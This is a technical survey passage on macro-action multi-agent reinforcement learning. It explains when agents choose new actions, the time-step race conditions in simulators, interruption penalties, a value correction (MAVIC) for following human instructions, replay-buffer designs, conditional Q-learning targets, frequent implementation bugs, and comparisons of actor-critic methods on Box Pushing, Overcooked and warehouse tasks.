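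All the robots followed one central policy, which normally gives a probability for every combination of macro-actions. To use it under the continue rule, Lyu and colleagues kept the macro-actions already running and rescaled the probabilities of the combinations that contained them. If $U$ is the group of robots that need a new macro-action, $\bar{U}$ the rest and $z$ everything the robots observe, the new choices have probability

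$$\hat{\pi}(m^{U} \mid m^{\bar{U}}, z) = \frac{\pi(m^{U}, m^{\bar{U}} \mid z)}{\pi(m^{\bar{U}} \mid z)}$$

For example, suppose the vehicle is on its way to jar 1. The policy gives probability 0.3 to that trip combined with the drone flying to jar 2, and 0.1 to the same trip combined with the drone flying to jar 3. If no other combination includes the vehicle's current trip, the drone picks jar 2 with probability $0.3/0.4$, or 75 per cent.

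The continue rule gave the best results in both tasks. Under the any rule, robots often failed to reach their destinations because the policy kept interrupting them on the way. Under the all rule, the drone had to wait for the slow vehicle and couldn't inspect the jars often enough. In Water Filling, some of the measured difference may come from the scoring, because the number of decisions in a batch affected the total reward recorded. The tool-delivery result is easier to interpret. In that task, the robots learned fastest and reached the highest reward under the continue rule.

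Lyu and colleagues also tested how much information the robots needed to share when choosing. In one version, each robot knew only its own observations and its teammates' current macro-actions. This version's average reward in Water Filling was −349, compared with −304 for the central policy, but in tool delivery it was only 4.4, compared with 17.1. The continue rule removes the need for messages to synchronise decisions, but a robot may still need information from its teammates to choose well.

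Later team methods such as *ToMacVF* also let an agent choose again only when its current macro-action has ended. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) does the same for simulated vehicles crossing conflicting roads, using skills that end on success or after a time limit.

### When a time step merges two events

Under the continue rule, the order in which agents finish can matter, because an agent that chooses second may be able to see what the first chose. A simulator with a fixed time step can lose that order. If one aircraft finishes at 3.1 seconds and another at 3.8, a simulator with one-second steps has both choose at the same moment. Menda and colleagues call this a race condition, and in their two-location example it forced both aircraft to stay put.

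Smaller time steps make race conditions rarer, but the cost rises quickly with the size of the team. Among $N$ agents there are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs whose events might fall into the same step. If the events are spread evenly over $T$ seconds and the step $\Delta T$ is short, the chance of at least one race condition is roughly

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2} \cdot \frac{\Delta T}{T}$$

To keep this chance constant, the step has to shrink roughly as $1/N^2$. Menda and colleagues simulated teams of 2 to 20 agents with three distributions of event times. To keep the chance below 10 per cent, they had to shrink the step roughly as $1/N^{2.2}$, so doubling the team means simulating about 4.6 times as many steps.

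An event-driven simulator avoids fixed time steps by jumping straight from one event to the next. For example, when an aircraft sets off for a fire, the simulator samples a flight time and schedules the arrival. The computation required often grows only in proportion to the number of agents. But because the simulator skips the flight itself, it can't represent two aircraft getting in each other's way.

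The learner has to work with real durations too. Menda and colleagues adapted an actor-critic method in which all agents use the same policy but act on their own observations. After a macro-action that lasts $\Delta t$ seconds, the method calculates how much better things went than the critic predicted:

$$\delta = r + e^{-\kappa \Delta t}\, V(o') - V(o)$$

Here $r$ is the discounted reward collected during the macro-action, $o$ and $o'$ are the observations before and after it, and $\kappa$ sets how fast future rewards lose value. In the firefighting task $\kappa$ was 0.02 per second, so a reward keeps 94 per cent of its value over a three-second action and 30 per cent over a one-minute flight. A positive $\delta$ makes the policy more likely to choose that macro-action again. The method also includes the surprises at later decisions, weighted by how many seconds later they came.

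They first tested the learner on six buses serving ten stops. Buses on a busy route tend to bunch because a late bus picks up more passengers and falls further behind. At each stop, a bus chose to wait an extra 0, 30, 60 or 90 seconds, and the team lost reward when the gaps between buses differed from six minutes. The learned policy spaced the buses evenly after about 100 simulated minutes. A simpler policy, which based the wait on three optimised thresholds, took about 200 minutes. Without any extra waiting, the buses travelled as one bunch.

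Menda and colleagues used the firefighting task to test the effect of the time step. Three aircraft had to put out nine fires, each of which took three seconds of work. Each attempt lasted about three seconds, with some random variation, so about half ended slightly too soon and the aircraft had to try again. The researchers trained policies in simulators with steps from 0.1 to 10 seconds, then tested them all in the event-driven simulator.

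Policies trained with steps shorter than a second did as well as policies trained without fixed steps, but those trained with steps longer than a second did much worse. The long steps rounded every attempt up to more than three seconds, so one attempt always put the fire out and the aircraft never learned to try again. With a step of exactly one second, the policies did well until the researchers cut the work needed to put out the fire from 3 seconds to 2.9999, which caused the same rounding problem. The researchers designed the task to expose this weakness, so the results show that it can occur but not how often.

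This matters when a team trains in a simulator and then works in the real world, but not in Box Pushing or Overcooked, where the time step is part of the task. A quick check is to halve the simulator's time step and see whether the trained policy still earns about the same reward.

### Interrupting an action for a better one

The any rule interrupts agents whether or not they have anything better to do. An agent can instead interrupt its own macro-action when another looks more valuable. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proved that this never hurts a single agent under certain conditions. At each step, the agent compares $Q(s,m)$, the value of continuing macro-action $m$, with $V(s)$, the value of choosing afresh under its current policy. If it interrupts only when

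$$Q(s,m) < V(s)$$

then its new behaviour is worth at least as much as the old from every state, and strictly more wherever there is some chance of an interruption. Each interruption replaces the rest of a macro-action with something more valuable, and later interruptions can only add to the gain.

The agent in the landmark example cut corners this way. In another example from Sutton and colleagues, an agent had to move a weight along a line and stop it at position 2, using one controller that stopped it at position 1 and another that moved it on from there. Running both controllers to completion took over 200 steps because the weight had to come almost to rest at position 1, while switching controllers early took 121 steps.

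The proof requires that the environment follow fixed rules and that the values be correct for the agent's current policy. An agent's teammates are part of its environment, so the guarantee still holds if one agent starts interrupting while its teammates keep to fixed policies, provided that the agent's values reflect those policies. It fails if several agents change their behaviour at once. Suppose two taxis are heading for different passengers when a third passenger appears between them. Each taxi calculates that it should switch, assuming that the other will carry on, so both switch and one makes a wasted trip.

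*Multi-agent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Termination* (Han, Böhmer and colleagues, 2019) studied this problem with agents that broadcast their current option so that teammates could plan around it. An agent that never interrupts its option is predictable but reacts late, while constant interruption makes its broadcasts useless. Reacting late hurt performance in the paper's taxi task, where rewards rose as the researchers cut options off after fewer steps.

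Their solution was to charge an agent a fixed price $\delta$ for ending an option, so that it switches only if

$$\max_{m'} Q(s,m') - \delta > Q(s,m)$$

The penalty for switching actions applies only to the agent's own calculation. If the penalty is zero, the agent switches whenever another action looks better. The table compares the three kinds of agent in the taxi task.

| When an agent may switch | How often it changed option | Changed after a new passenger appeared | Average steps until it changed |
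|---|---|---|---|
| Only when its option ends | 10.9% | 3% | 6.86 |
| Whenever another option looks better | 59.9% | 77% | 1.15 |
| When another option is worth the price | 24.1% | 63% | 1.61 |

Penalizing agents for switching actions cut the number of switches by more than half, and the agents still responded to most new passengers within about two steps. They switched 28.1 per cent of the time near a passenger and 16.8 per cent of the time far from one. A designer who lets agents interrupt their actions should probably start with a penalty above zero and lower it only if the agents respond too slowly.

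### Human instructions that change the goal

Interruption creates another problem when the agents' goal changes. Lin, Marchesini and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Instruction Compliance in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams to follow instructions from people, such as "don't use the left cutting board". Agents normally follow the continue rule, but when an instruction arrives or expires, every running macro-action stops and all agents choose again. Each kind of instruction $c$, including no instruction, has its own reward function.

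The obvious approach is to add the current instruction to what the agents observe and train them as usual. Suppose they have no instruction, written $\varnothing$, and one arrives at the next step with probability $\beta$. The ordinary value update then gives

$$V(s,\varnothing) = \mathbb{E}\left( r + \gamma \left( \beta\, V(s',c) + (1-\beta)\, V(s',\varnothing) \right) \right)$$

The value of working without an instruction now depends on how well the agents would do if they received one. If a position beside the left cutting board is worth 90 for the ordinary task but −50 under an instruction not to use that board, and $\beta$ is 0.2, its average value falls to 62. The agents may then avoid the board even when nobody has told them to. The values also mix in the other direction, so agents may ignore an instruction that conflicts with a large reward from the ordinary task. Lin and colleagues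 call this mixing cross-contamination.

Their method, MAVIC (Macro-Action Value Correction for Instruction Compliance), changes the update at the moment the instruction changes. Suppose a macro-action has run for $\tau$ steps under instruction $c$ when instruction $c'$ replaces it, and $h'$ is the agent's history at that point. MAVIC adds a correction to the reward $r$ collected so far:

$$r + \gamma^{\tau}\left( V(h',c) - V(h',c') \right)$$

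The ordinary update then adds $\gamma^{\tau} V(h',c')$, which cancels the last term and leaves

$$r + \gamma^{\tau} V(h',c)$$

The agent therefore learns from the interrupted macro-action as if the instruction had stayed the same. For example, if an instruction arrives two steps into a walk, with a penalty of 0.1 per step, $\gamma = 0.98$ and the same values of 90 and −50, the ordinary update gives the walk a value of about −48, while the corrected update gives it about 86.

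Lin and colleagues proved that, if the values are exact, a policy that is best for the corrected problem is also best under each instruction separately. In practice, a neural network estimates the values, and the guarantees are no stronger than those of the underlying actor-critic method. Each instruction is encoded for the network by BERT, an existing language model that they left unchanged during training.

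The tests of MAVIC used Box Pushing, warehouse tool delivery and an Overcooked task with more cooking steps than the salad task. One comparison method, "naive", used the same rewards without the correction. Another, "switch", gave the agents either one instruction or none for each whole training episode, so no episode mixed two goals. A team that never trained with instructions showed how well agents could do on the ordinary task alone. The returns below come from tests without instructions, and compliance is the share of instructions the agents followed when instructions arrived at random times.

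| Method | Overcooked: return | Compliance | Box Pushing: return | Compliance | Warehouse: return | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAVIC | 122.3 | 99% | 288.3 | 99% | 438.9 | 93% |
| Naive | 3.6 | 93% | 270.6 | 5% | 359.1 | 92% |
| Switch | 104.0 | 99% | 267.9 | 6% | 454.5 | 86% |
| No instructions in training | 152.3 | – | 290.4 | – | 473.7 | – |

The naive method failed in opposite ways in two of the tasks. In Box Pushing, the robots ignored the instruction; following it would have meant giving up a reward of 300 for the big box. In Overcooked, the agents obeyed, but they also avoided the tomato and the left cutting board when no instruction applied, so they never finished a dish.

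The switch method avoids mixing goals, but its agents never practise changing goals mid-task. They also see little of the task under some instructions. For example, agents that obey "don't move" from the start of an episode never leave their starting positions. The method's results varied widely between training runs, and in some Overcooked runs the agents never learned the ordinary task.

MAVIC was the only method that did well on both measures in all three tasks, although learning to follow instructions still lowered its return when it was given none. Compared with the team trained without instructions, its return was about 20 per cent lower in Overcooked, 7 per cent lower in the warehouse and less than 1 per cent lower in Box Pushing. The switch method also had a slightly higher return than MAVIC in the warehouse.

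Another warehouse experiment tested whether the correction needs both of its terms. Lin and colleagues removed the value of the new instruction from the update but did not put back the value of continuing under the old one, so the update treated an interruption as the end of the task, with no value afterwards. Without instructions, the team did about as well as with the full method, earning 420.1 compared with 423.4, so a test without interruptions would have missed the fault. When instructions interrupted the team, the share of episodes it completed fell from 96.9 to 4.4 per cent, and its return after a change of instruction fell from 264.4 to −17.

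The correction depends on accurate value estimates, which are hard to get for rare instructions. Lin and colleagues also used small teams with ready-made macro-actions. The agents handled new wordings of familiar instructions well and followed "i will get plate 1" 99 per cent of the time. But they nearly always responded to impossible instructions, such as "fly", with the same macro-action. A team that takes instructions from people would need a separate check for requests it can't carry out.

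## Recording experience when actions end at different times

Because agents under the continue rule finish their actions at different times, the training program needs rules for when an action counts as complete and which rewards belong to it. Xiao and colleagues developed two ways of recording this for deep Q-learning, with a separate record for each agent in decentralised training and one shared record for the whole team in fully centralised training.

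### Why a step-by-step record misleads the learner

For experience replay, the program usually saves the agent's observation, action, reward and next observation in a replay buffer at every time step. It then samples entries from the buffer to update the network. With primitive actions, each entry records one complete action and its result.

If experience were recorded at every step, a macro-action lasting six steps would fill six entries, but only the last would record its outcome. The agent receives a new macro-observation only when the macro-action ends, so the first five entries have the same observation before and after. If the learner treats one of these five as a completed macro-action, it assumes that the agent is back where it started and can choose again. Suppose the best choice there has a value of 80, each step gives a reward of $-0.1$, and the discount factor is 0.98. After one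 step of a pointless walk, the learner would estimate the walk's value as $-0.1 + 0.98 \times 80 = 78.3$, and every other long macro-action would likewise look nearly as good as the best one.

Replay also causes problems in teams that use primitive actions. Omidshafiei, Pazis and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, note that earlier researchers had found they needed to turn replay off when training multiple agents. If each agent draws its own samples, one may learn an action that suits one plan while its teammate learns an action that suits another, and the combination can be arbitrarily bad. They instead trained all agents on samples from the same stretches of time. Xiao and colleagues kept this rule but changed what each replay entry contains.

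### A separate record for each agent

The decentralised record is called Mac-CERTs, short for Macro-Action Concurrent Experience Replay Trajectories. Each entry for agent $i$ has four parts:

$$\langle z_i, m_i, z_i', r_i^c \rangle$$

Here $z_i$ is the macro-observation the agent had when it chose macro-action $m_i$, and $z_i'$ is the one it received afterwards. The last part, $r_i^c$, is the discounted total of the team's rewards since $m_i$ began. If $m_i$ starts at step $t_i$ and lasts $\tau_i$ steps, the final total is

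$$r_i^c = \sum_{t=t_i}^{t_i+\tau_i-1} \gamma^{\,t-t_i} r_t$$

At every time step, the program writes an entry that includes the reward accumulated so far. While the macro-action is still running, the program copies $z_i$ into $z_i'$. It doesn't need the agent's primitive actions or observations.

For each update, the program samples the same stretch of time for all agents. It then discards each agent's entries from steps where that agent's macro-action was still running, which leaves one entry per completed macro-action. Xiao and colleagues call this "squeezed" experience. The reward total accumulates from the start of the macro-action, so the final entry is complete even if the sampled stretch began halfway through.

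Suppose agent 1 in Overcooked starts chopping a tomato, which takes three steps. Meanwhile, agent 2 takes two steps to fetch a plate, then starts another macro-action that lasts more than one step. The team receives rewards of −0.1, −0.1 and 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.98. (The real task would also deduct 0.1 on the last step.) The table shows the running totals, including the joint total that a centralised learner would use.

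| Step | Reward | Agent 1's total | Agent 2's total | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.198 | −0.198, action ends | −0.198, joint action ends |
| 3 | 10 | 9.406, action ends | 10, new action running | 10, joint action ends |

Agent 1's final total is

$$-0.1 + 0.98 \times (-0.1) + 0.98^2 \times 10 = 9.406$$

After filtering, agent 1 has one entry with a reward of 9.406, and agent 2 has one with a reward of −0.198. The team shares every reward, so the total for agent 2's new macro-action will also include the 10 from agent 1's chopping.

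The Q-learning target adds the discounted value of the agent's best next choice:

$$y_i = r_i^c + \gamma^{\tau_i} \max_{m'} Q_i(h_i', m')$$

The history $h_i'$ contains the agent's macro-actions and macro-observations up to and including $z_i'$. If agent 1's best next choice is worth 50, its target is $9.406 + 0.98^3 \times 50$, or about 56.5. Training moves $Q_i(h_i, m_i)$ towards this number.

Xiao and colleagues made two standard changes to this update. The first was double Q-learning, in which the current network picks the next macro-action and an older copy of the network estimates its value. This reduces the overestimation caused by taking the maximum of several uncertain estimates, which tends to select those with large positive errors. The second was hysteretic learning, which applies a smaller learning rate when the target is lower than the current estimate. A robot that chose well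 may get a poor result because its teammate was exploring, and the smaller rate keeps it from abandoning that choice too quickly. The smaller rate also applies when a poor result comes from chance in the environment, so hysteretic learning can leave an agent too optimistic about risky actions.

### A single record for the team

A centralised learner estimates the value of joint macro-actions. A joint macro-action ends as soon as any agent finishes its own macro-action, so Xiao and colleagues close each entry in the experience record at that point. They call this record Macro-Action Joint Experience Replay Trajectories (Mac-JERTs).

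Each entry contains all agents' macro-observations and macro-actions and one joint reward total, which starts again from zero after any agent finishes. In the timeline above, the first joint macro-action is chopping combined with fetching the plate. It lasts two steps and earns −0.198. The second combines the rest of the chopping with agent 2's new macro-action, lasts one step and earns 10. The joint record therefore splits the reward in agent 1's single entry into two parts. No reward has gone missing, because discounting the later part by the two steps before it gives the same total:

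$$-0.198 + 0.98^2 \times 10 = 9.406$$

Filtering works as before, except that the program keeps an entry if any agent finished a macro-action at that step. In a ten-step example from Xiao's thesis, one agent completes two macro-actions and the other completes five. They finish together once, so six entries remain in the joint record.

Larger teams benefit less from this filtering. Suppose each agent's macro-action has a 10 per cent chance of ending at any step, independently of the others. An agent's own record then keeps 10 per cent of the time steps on average, whatever the team's size. The joint record keeps 19 per cent with two agents and 65 per cent with ten. A centralised learner for ten agents would therefore carry rewards back through about two-thirds as many updates as with primitive actions.

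The two records can share a buffer. *Learning Multi-Robot Decentralized Macro-Action-Based Policies via a Centralized Q-Net* (Xiao, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) stores each agent's total reward alongside the joint total and trains both kinds of network from the same experience. Policy-gradient methods use similar records. However, *ToMacVF* criticises the joint record for splitting the reward of an action that is still running, and replaces it.

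### Choosing only for agents that have finished

The obvious target for the joint record takes the best next joint macro-action:

$$y = \vec{r}^{\,c} + \gamma^{\vec{\tau}} \max_{\vec{m}'} Q(\vec{h}', \vec{m}')$$

Here $\vec{r}^{\,c}$ is the joint reward total, $\vec{\tau}$ is the number of steps until the first agent finished, and $\vec{h}'$ is the team's combined history. The maximum is wrongly taken over new macro-actions for every agent, including those that are still busy. This matches the any rule, but the team follows the continue rule.

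Xiao and colleagues fix this with a conditional target, which keeps the unfinished macro-actions as they are and maximises only over the agents that have finished. If $U$ is the group of agents that have finished and $\bar{U}$ the rest, the target becomes

$$y = \vec{r}^{\,c} + \gamma^{\vec{\tau}} \max_{m'^{U}} Q(\vec{h}', m'^{U}, m^{\bar{U}})$$

For example, suppose one Box Pushing robot has just reached the big box while the other is still walking to a small one. If both robots were free to choose, the best plan would be for the second robot to turn round and help with the big box, which has a value of 80. But the second robot can't switch until it reaches the small box, and the best plan that allows for this has a value of only 60. If the joint macro-action that just ended lasted two steps and earned a reward of −0.198, the unconditional target is $-0.198 + 0.98^2 \times 80$, or about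 76.6, while the conditional target is about 57.4. The unconditional learner would therefore miss much of the loss in return from sending a robot to the wrong box.

With the same value estimates, the unconditional target is never lower than the conditional one, because it takes the maximum over a larger set that includes every option available to the team. Its errors therefore don't cancel out, and each inflated value becomes part of the target for the decision before it.

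In the walled Overcooked layout, where each of the three agents has 15 macro-actions, the target calculation compares all 3,375 joint choices only if all three have finished. If two have finished, it compares 225, and if only one has, it compares 15.

Taking the maximum over fewer choices also tends to reduce overestimation. If all the choices were equally good and their estimates had independent, normally distributed errors, the highest of 15 estimates would be about 1.7 standard deviations too high on average, and the highest of 3,375 about 3.6. Double Q-learning reduces this bias for both targets, but the unconditional target can still be based on macro-actions that busy agents can't start.

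Even with the conditional target, centralised Q-learning is still slow in Overcooked, because the network has to estimate a value for every combination of the agents' macro-actions.

### Testing the conditional target in Box Pushing

Xiao and colleagues compared the two targets in centralised learners on Box Pushing grids from 4 by 4 to 30 by 30 cells, averaging over 40 runs. On the smallest grid, the two targets did about equally well. Macro-actions there are so short that the robots often start or finish together. When both robots finish at the same step, both are free to choose, so the two targets are identical.

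On grids from 6 by 6 to 10 by 10, the unconditional target did less harm early in training, but the learner's final results were worse. Xiao attributes the early performance to random exploration, which reduced the effect of the faulty estimates until the errors accumulated. On the 20 by 20 and 30 by 30 grids, where walks are longer and the robots finish together less often, the conditional target gave better results.

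The researchers did not report how often the robots finished together, so their explanation rests on the pattern across grid sizes, though a simple calculation supports it. If one robot walks to a box while the other takes one-step actions, the joint record gains an entry at every step. The walking robot is still busy at the end of one of the two entries in a two-step walk, and 14 of the 15 in a 15-step walk. The test used only two robots, and the unconditional target should become less accurate in larger teams, where more agents are usually busy when one finishes.

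### Coding errors and how they show up

The easiest mistake is to discount the next value by $\gamma$ instead of $\gamma^\tau$, because some published formulas do. In their follow-up work, Xiao and colleagues print a single $\gamma$ in the targets and sum the rewards without discounting. Xiao's thesis discounts the rewards and uses $\gamma^\tau in its value equations, but its Q-learning targets again have a single $\gamma$. Xiao and colleagues' 2022 actor-critic work has the correct exponent in its critic targets.

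Discounting by a single $\gamma$ instead of $\gamma^\tau$ overvalues long macro-actions, as in the earlier Box Pushing example. Agents trained this way choose long macro-actions when short ones would work as well, and the network predicts higher values than the team earns. A designer can detect the error by comparing the predicted value of the first choice in an episode with the average return, discounted at every time step. A gap that grows with the size of the grid suggests that the exponent is wrong. The program also has to save $\tau$ before filtering, because filtering removes the entries needed to calculate it.

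Discounting within a macro-action's reward total must start when the macro-action starts. One equation in the appendix to the actor-critic work uses $\gamma^t$, which discounts from the beginning of the episode, although the main text has the correct version. With $\gamma = 0.98$, a reward of 10 on the first step of a macro-action that starts at step 100 would count as only 1.3. The agents would appear to learn the opening of the task but respond little to later rewards.

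Programs that keep both records can easily reset the wrong total. An agent's total should return to zero only when its own macro-action ends. Suppose the reward of 10 in the timeline had arrived at step 2 instead of step 3. Agent 1's total should then be about 9.6, but if the program reset it when agent 2 finished, it would be −0.1. This error would make long macro-actions look poor in training whenever teammates were running short ones.

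The filter needs an explicit flag that marks the end of each macro-action. It cannot rely on a change in the macro-observation, because a robot that stays put in front of the big box for one step sees the same thing before and after. The filter would discard that entry, and the robot would never learn the value of waiting. Checking whether the macro-action has changed fails too, because an agent can choose the same one twice in a row.

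An episode may also end while some agents are still carrying out macro-actions. In Overcooked, one agent delivers the salad and earns the team a reward of 200, while its teammates may be halfway through other macro-actions. If the filter drops their unfinished entries, their records will not include the reward. The program should mark every running macro-action as finished when the task ends and add no future value to the target. Without this step, the value estimates of the agent that usually delivers will rise faster than its teammates' estimates.

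Recurrent networks need extra care because their memory depends on the order of earlier entries. CleanMARL's *Training details*, the documentation for a software library, explains that many multi-agent methods store whole episodes so the network can process the full sequence. Another option is to sample part of an episode and use its first few entries only to initialise the memory. With macro-actions, the program must filter the sequence before the network processes it. During execution, each decentralised network should update its memory only when its own agent finishes an action, and a centralised network should update whenever any agent finishes one. If the memory updates at every time step during execution but only at completed actions during training, the training error can be low even though the team performs badly.

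A centralised learner also has to treat unfinished macro-actions as fixed when it chooses new ones. Suppose agent 1 is fetching the lettuce when agent 2 finishes, and the highest-valued joint macro-action sends agent 1 for the tomato and agent 2 for the lettuce. If the program assigns agent 2 its part of that joint macro-action and lets agent 1 continue, both agents go for the lettuce. Frequent duplicated errands in the log are a sign of this error.

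Two short tests will catch many of these mistakes before training starts. In the first, the program should reproduce the three-step timeline, with 9.406 in agent 1's record and −0.198 followed by 10 in the joint record. In the second, every macro-action lasts one step, so both records should keep every entry and both joint targets should reduce to the ordinary Q-learning target.

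## Choosing between decentralised and centralised training

Agents can learn from their own individual experience, the team's joint experience or a combination of the two. Joint experience helps a learner recognise good teamwork, but it also contains more information to process, and agents trained with it may have to act without it afterwards. In 2022, Xiao and colleagues defined four actor-critic approaches to this trade-off and compared them in Box Pushing, Overcooked and a simulated warehouse.

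### How a critic improves a policy

Like the method that Menda and colleagues used for buses and aircraft, all four methods subtract the critic's prediction from the outcome of each macro-action $m$ to get a difference, $\delta$. If $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, training changes them in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left( \delta \, \nabla_\theta \log \Psi_\theta(m \mid h) \right)$$

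Here $J$ is the expected return and $\Psi_\theta(m \mid h)$ is the probability that the policy chooses $m$ after history $h$. The gradient of the logarithm points towards parameter values that make $m$ more likely, so a positive $\delta$ raises the probability of $m$ and a negative one lowers it. Suppose a simple policy keeps a numerical preference for each of four macro-actions and chooses them equally often. With a step size of 0.1, an outcome 2 points better than expected raises the chosen macro-action's probability from 25 to about 29 per cent, while an outcome 2 points worse than expected lowers it to about 21 per cent.

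Without subtracting the critic's estimate, an agent that earned 50 in a situation where the usual return is 60 would become more likely to repeat its mistake. The critic estimates the value of the situation rather than the value of a particular joint macro-action, because an estimate that depended on every teammate's latest choice would add noise to the updates.

### Four combinations of actor and critic

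The four methods differ in who chooses the actions, what information the critic is given and which record the reward is taken from. In the table, $x$ stands for whatever team-wide information is available during training, such as the true state or the joint history.

| Method | Who chooses | What the critic knows | Difference $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners (Mac-IAC) | Each agent | That agent's history | $r_i^c + \gamma^{\tau_i} V_i(h_i') - V_i(h_i)$ |
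| Central controller (Mac-CAC) | One policy for the whole team | The joint history | $\vec{r}^{\,c} + \gamma^{\vec{\tau}} V(\vec{h}') - V(\vec{h})$ |
| Shared critic (Naive Mac-IACC) | Each agent | Team information | $\vec{r}^{\,c} + \gamma^{\vec{\tau}} V(x') - V(x)$ |
| Individual informed critics (Mac-IAICC) | Each agent | Team information, with a separate critic for each agent | $r_i^c + \gamma^{\tau_i} V_i(x') - V_i(x)$ |

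Mac-IAC uses decentralised training. Each agent updates its policy and critic when its own macro-action ends, using the total reward $r_i^c$ and duration $\tau_i$ from its own record.

Mac-CAC is fully centralised. It updates whenever any agent finishes its macro-action, using the joint total reward $\vec{r}^{\,c}$ and the joint duration $\vec{\tau}$. Its policy then chooses new macro-actions for the agents that have finished, given the macro-actions the others are still running.

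Naive Mac-IACC and Mac-IAICC both use centralised training for decentralised execution (CTDE), so the agents can discard the critics after training. With primitive actions, all agents can share one critic because their actions end at the same time. Naive Mac-IACC uses the same design with macro-actions, which Xiao and colleagues call technically incorrect.

### Why a shared critic misjudges long actions

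In the three-step Overcooked timeline, agent 1 chops a tomato for three steps, agent 2 finishes fetching a plate after two, and the reward of 10 arrives on step 3. The joint record has one entry for steps 1 and 2 and another for step 3. When agent 1 finishes, Naive Mac-IACC updates agent 1's policy from the second entry alone, which leaves out the first two steps of chopping.

Suppose the situation was worth 45 before either agent chose and is worth 50 once the tomato is in pieces. After step 2 the chopping is nearly done, so an accurate critic gives that situation a value of $10 + 0.98 \times 50 = 59$. The shared critic then calculates

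$$\delta = 10 + 0.98 \times 50 - 59 = 0$$

Agent 1 made a good decision, but its policy learns nothing from it. With its own critic, as in Mac-IAICC, the comparison starts from the moment when agent 1 chose to chop:

$$\delta_1 = 9.406 + 0.98^3 \times 50 - 45 \approx 11.5$$

The improvement did appear in the shared critic's values, but in the entry that ended at step 2, which updates only agent 2. Agent 2 therefore gets a $\delta$ of about 11.5 for fetching a plate. Mac-IAICC doesn't prevent this, because the input to agent 2's critic also shows that the tomato is nearly chopped. But agent 2 would have received much the same bonus for any other two-step macro-action, so the effect mostly averages out over many episodes. Averaging doesn't restore the credit missing from agent 1's update.

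When all agents finish together, the two CTDE methods calculate the same thing. The more often teammates finish during an agent's macro-action, the less of that macro-action the shared critic covers. If each teammate has a 10 per cent chance of finishing at each step, the chance that no teammate finishes during the first nine steps of a ten-step macro-action is 39 per cent with one teammate and 6 per cent with three.

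Mac-IAICC needs one critic for each agent, and each critic has to track events that happen while its agent is busy. The critic's recurrent network receives a new joint entry whenever any agent finishes a macro-action, but the method trains the critic only on entries where its own agent finished. In the timeline, agent 1's critic receives the information about the plate at step 2, but the method doesn't calculate an error for it until step 3. More recently, *Agent-Centric Actor-Critic for Asynchronous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* changes how critics combine these histories, and *Asynchronous Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, 2025) changes how a team divides credit.

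### Guiding separate Q-networks with a central one

Q-learning has no separate actor for a critic to help train, so Xiao and colleagues use team information differently in their method, MacDec-MADDRQN. It trains a Q-network for each agent to use later, and also trains a central Q-network on the joint record.

The agents use double Q-learning as before, except that the central network picks the next macro-action. It finds the best next joint macro-action, leaving unfinished macro-actions as they are, and the agent takes its own part of that plan, $m_i^*$. With the exponent that the original formula leaves out, the target is

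$$y_i = r_i^c + \gamma^{\tau_i} Q_i^{-}(h_i', m_i^*)$$

where $Q_i^-$ is the older copy of the agent's own network.

Suppose a Box Pushing robot has just reached the big box. Its value estimates are 18 for going to a small box and 12 for pushing the big one, because it has often pushed alone and been penalised. If the robot used only its own estimates, the target for the walk to the big box would use 18, so the walk's value would depend on going to a small box next. With centralised training, if its teammate is in place, the central network selects Push for both robots and the target uses 12. The target is lower at first, but the value of the walk now depends on the value of pushing and rises as joint pushes start to succeed. However, the central network may select actions using information that the robot won't have when it has to choose alone.

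The designer also has to decide whether the central network or the agents' own networks control exploration during training. If the central network chooses the macro-actions, apart from occasional random choices, the agents cooperate more often and collect more examples of success. If each agent chooses from its own network, the data better reflects what the agents will be able to do later. Xiao and colleagues avoided this choice by running two copies of the simulator in parallel. The central network explores and learns in one, while the agents explore and learn in the other. The central network still picks the macro-actions used in the agents' learning targets.

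### The warehouse task

The warehouse task combines long actions, delayed rewards and robots that see different things. Each person in a workshop works through four subtasks. They already have the tool for the first and need a particular tool for each of the other three. A robot arm finds tools and hands them to mobile robots, which carry them to the workshops. The robots have to learn the order in which the tools are needed from the rewards.

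A correct tool earns 100 points, minus 20 if the person is already waiting for it. The step and hand-over penalties described earlier also apply. A mobile robot can wait at the table for a tool, go to any workshop, or go to the tool room.

The arm observes which tools it has laid out and which robots are waiting beside it, but not the people. A mobile robot observes its own position and what it is carrying. It can observe how many tools are ready only from the tool room, and which subtask a person has reached only from that person's workshop.

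For the actor-critic comparison, Xiao and colleagues used five scenarios with two or three mobile robots.

| Scenario | People | Steps for each person's four subtasks | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 27, 20, 20, 20 | 200 steps |
| B | 3 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 250 steps |
| C | 3 | 38 each for two people, 27 each for the third | 250 steps |
| D | 4 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 300 steps |
| E | 2 | 18, 15, 15, 15 for one person; 48, 18, 15, 15 for the other | 200 steps |

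The arm is the bottleneck because it needs ten steps to find and pass on each tool. In scenario A, both people need their second tool at step 27. If the arm never pauses, it has passed on two tools by step 20, which leaves seven steps for the second delivery. A robot moving 0.8 units per step can cover 5.6 units in that time, and the space measures 5 by 7 units. If the arm fetched all three tools for one person first, the other person's first delivery would not leave the table until step 40. In scenario D, four people need a tool at step 40 and the arm takes 40 steps to pass on four tools, so at least one delivery has to be late.

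### How the four methods compared

Xiao and colleagues trained each method 20 times on each task, testing the policies on ten episodes after every 100 training episodes. They tuned the settings separately for each method and chose them mainly by final return. In this version of Box Pushing, agents earned 300 points for the big box and 20 for a small box, and lost 10 for hitting the boundary or pushing the big box alone. Both kinds of central critic in the CTDE methods received the full state in Box Pushing and the joint history in the other tasks.

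| Task | Mac-IAC | Mac-CAC | Naive Mac-IACC | Mac-IAICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Pushing | Settles for two small boxes | Near the best possible return | Good on a small grid, poor on larger ones | Close to Mac-CAC |
| Overcooked, open layout | Solves the task well | Learns more slowly | Learns faster than Mac-IAICC at first | Ends slightly higher than Naive Mac-IACC and is steadier |
| Overcooked, walled layout | Behind Mac-IAICC | Behind Mac-IAICC | Worse and more variable than Mac-IAICC | Best |
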